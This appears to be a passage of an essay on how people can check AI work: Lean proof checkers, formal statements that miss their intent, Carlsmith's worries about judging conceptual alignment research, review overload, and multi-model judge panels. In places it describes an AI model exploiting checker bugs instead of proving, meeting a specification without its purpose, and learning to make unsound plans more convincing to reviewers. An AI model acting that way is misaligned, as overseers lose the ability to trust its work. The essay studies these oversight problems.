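Proof checkers are programs too, and may have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people wondered whether an AI model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen this happen except when someone asked for it. Programmers responded by writing more checkers, since different programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

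This is the best available example of people judging work with far less expertise than doing it requires. The volunteers who certified the proof did not need to be able to find it or even understand it, and in their statement they look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas. They had a complete certificate and a perfect specification. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis, so Alpöge had no say in what would count as success.

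### Does the theorem say what people meant?

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended, and a very small detail can make it wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The two lines look right, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

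That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. The dangerous slips make a statement too easy to prove. Suppose a typing error turned a theorem into a claim about every number that is both at least 3 and less than 3. The claim would be true because no such numbers exist, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

An expert would spot that immediately, but some statements rest on a great many definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of an important family of mathematical objects. The proof's crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions for the most exotic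 groups. According to the post, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works.

Sometimes the theorem stated in the formal code is not the one the paper advertises. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of its results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

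Experts faced a harder version of this problem with quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes some of the forces between particles. OpenAI produced a machine-checked proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and five physicists reviewed it as a committee. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, but the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

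The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the object OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote its own, stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

The Yang–Mills case differed from the Riemann hypothesis in who wrote the acceptance test. Mathematicians had agreed on the wording of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, and volunteers could certify the proof in a day. For Yang–Mills, the supplier proposed the test, and only people who knew the physics could see that passing it was not enough. The committee was still comparing the definitions with standard physics and mathematics on November 3, and reported the outcome later that month. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on, a fault that proof checkers do not test for.

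The committee therefore left the work to the supplier but wrote the tests itself, as the Japanese half-shaft customer does. To write them, it needed physicists who had spent years working on such theories, but it did not need to be able to produce the proof itself.

### Research that nobody can test

Most work does not produce a theorem. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asks how people could trust AI to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. He categorizes research by how people evaluate it.

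Work is easiest to evaluate when its goal is to raise or lower a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate, because somebody has to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But scientists can make predictions and run more experiments, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is like ordinary science, and is fairly optimistic about automating that research.

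Carlsmith is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debates. It also includes part of alignment research, such as working out whether an overall safety plan makes sense before anyone can test it. People evaluate such work by thinking and arguing about it, and no experiment reveals who was right. Experts in these fields keep disagreeing for decades, so he has less confidence in their judgment.

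Weak judgment is a problem even without deception. Suppose that 1 in 10 of an AI model's safety plans is sound, and that reviewers approve 80% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones. Of 1,000 plans, they approve 80 sound and 180 unsound, so only 31% of the approved plans are sound. Producing 10,000 plans leaves that share unchanged. If developers train the model on the reviewers' approval, it may learn to make unsound plans more convincing, which would lower the share.

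People can judge one another's conceptual work partly because they know something about how the author produced it. Collins needed similar knowledge to judge Joe Weber's paper. A researcher usually has good reason to think that a colleague was honestly trying to get the answer right, but Carlsmith points out that evidence of this is harder to get for an AI model.

Overseers can try to get this evidence by studying how a model behaves in many situations or by examining its internal workings. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

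Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first. AI models could then run huge numbers of experiments on debate, critique and ways of detecting deception, and people could use the results to oversee the conceptual work. He notes that this would be useful even if models only matched the best human researchers, so overseers would not at first have to judge work far beyond human ability. The plan seems reasonable, but it depends on whether methods that work on questions with known answers also work on questions without them. Carlsmith admits this is uncertain. He doubts that a giant team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the job into small tasks and listened to AI models debate it.

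Firms also face conceptual questions. A carmaker can test a shaft in an afternoon, but may wait years to learn whether a new strategy makes money. Even then, it will not know what a different strategy would have earned.

### More output than anyone can read

People may also fail to judge AI work that is well within their ability because there is too much of it. Martin Monperrus, who writes about software, estimates that a careful reader needs a few hours to evaluate a research paper, while an AI model can draft fifty. At three hours each, evaluating fifty papers would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

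At three hours each, one person would need about a year to read OpenAI's 722 papers, and a serious check of a mathematics paper can take much longer. Only about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. By mid-November, authors or readers had found a sign error that led to the retraction of three of the papers without code. For many of the papers with code, nobody had yet systematically done the tests that the Xena post recommends.

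Checking by computer also needs resources. The Xena post describes first-hand an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The reviewer's own machine ran out of memory, so the reviewer had to use a 96-core computer provided by Anthropic, the company whose proof was being checked.

Businesses seem to face the same limit with software. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* describes companies whose AI tools produce more code than their staff can review. Often, "the code ships anyway." The article reports on an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, in which AI makes work cheap to produce but not to check. Competition then pushes firms to use unchecked work, and the risk builds up unnoticed.

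This is a plausible model of what firms have reason to do. Monperrus likewise argues from the difference in speed and predicts that overworked reviewers will end up approving everything. But neither gives figures on how much unread code firms release or how often it fails.

A firm that can't read everything could read a random sample. Suppose that AI tools make 10,000 changes to a firm's software in a month, and 50 of them contain a serious flaw. Reviewers who carefully read 500 changes will find two or three flaws on average. That gives the firm a rough idea of the work's quality, but about 47 flaws remain in the product. Sampling is a good way to decide whether to keep using a tool, but it will probably miss a single disastrous change.

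Monperrus would have AI do the reviewing as well. Catalini and colleagues call this a "tempting shortcut", because a checker that makes the same assumptions as the producer may miss the same errors. Catalini expects the winners to be companies that understand the risks of AI work well enough to accept liability for it. Their customers would get a kind of warranty, though it would be difficult, as usual, to trace a failure to its cause.

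Catalini also worries about where future reviewers will come from, since AI is taking over the junior jobs in which people used to learn. Reviewers who never held those jobs would resemble Fiat's engineers, who managed projects without having designed the parts. The paper cites research that found employment of younger workers fell by around 16% in occupations exposed to AI, though hiring may have fallen for other reasons too.

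### How far an AI model resembles a supplier

An AI model is like an outside supplier in the ways that caused carmakers the most trouble. Somebody has to specify the work, and the model may meet the specification without serving the purpose behind it. Users judge the model mostly by tests and its own explanations. They may also lose skill by leaving the work to it.

In other ways, a firm that uses AI is better off than a carmaker that buys its brakes from a supplier. The firm can have an AI model do the same task a hundred times from scratch and see how often the answers agree, whereas no supplier would design the same brake a hundred times. The firm can also reword the request or ask the model for arguments against its own design.

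A firm can also measure its checkers cheaply. Leike's method of planting flaws would help with the problem of reviewers who get worse without anyone noticing. A firm could ask an AI model to slip serious flaws into 20 sound designs each year, and count how many its reviewers catch. If the count fell from 16 to 6, the firm would know that the reviewers had changed, whatever had happened to the supplier. (Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, as Leike acknowledges, so the count is better for showing a trend than for estimating how many real flaws get through.)

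A firm can also easily ask more AI models to check the work, but copies of one model are not independent judges. When Carro and colleagues increased their panels from three AI judges to seven, accuracy did not improve significantly. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that used five different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers had given the judges true or false beliefs, and the different models also had different personas, so the experiment does not show how much real models' faults overlap. It still suggests that a firm should get its checkers from different developers.

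Proof checkers can also share faults, but these faults have a better remedy. People working independently can each write a new checker from the published rules of Lean's logic, without knowing anything about the proof. Nobody has comparable rules for a good brake design or a sound safety plan.

The comparison with firms is least reassuring when the overseer needs help. Britain's defence ministry could call in Electric Boat, which had designed working submarines. Toyota had never made electronics, but it could hire engineers who had. If an AI model does work that no person can do, there may be no human experts to consult or hire. The overseer would then have to rely on other AI models, or on people whose knowledge comes from easier versions of the work.

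For now, some people can still write stronger tests. The Yang–Mills committee could do so because its members had learned physics by doing it, before AI could do it for them. If AI models come to do most of the research in a field, its next generation of experts will have to learn to write such tests in some other way.
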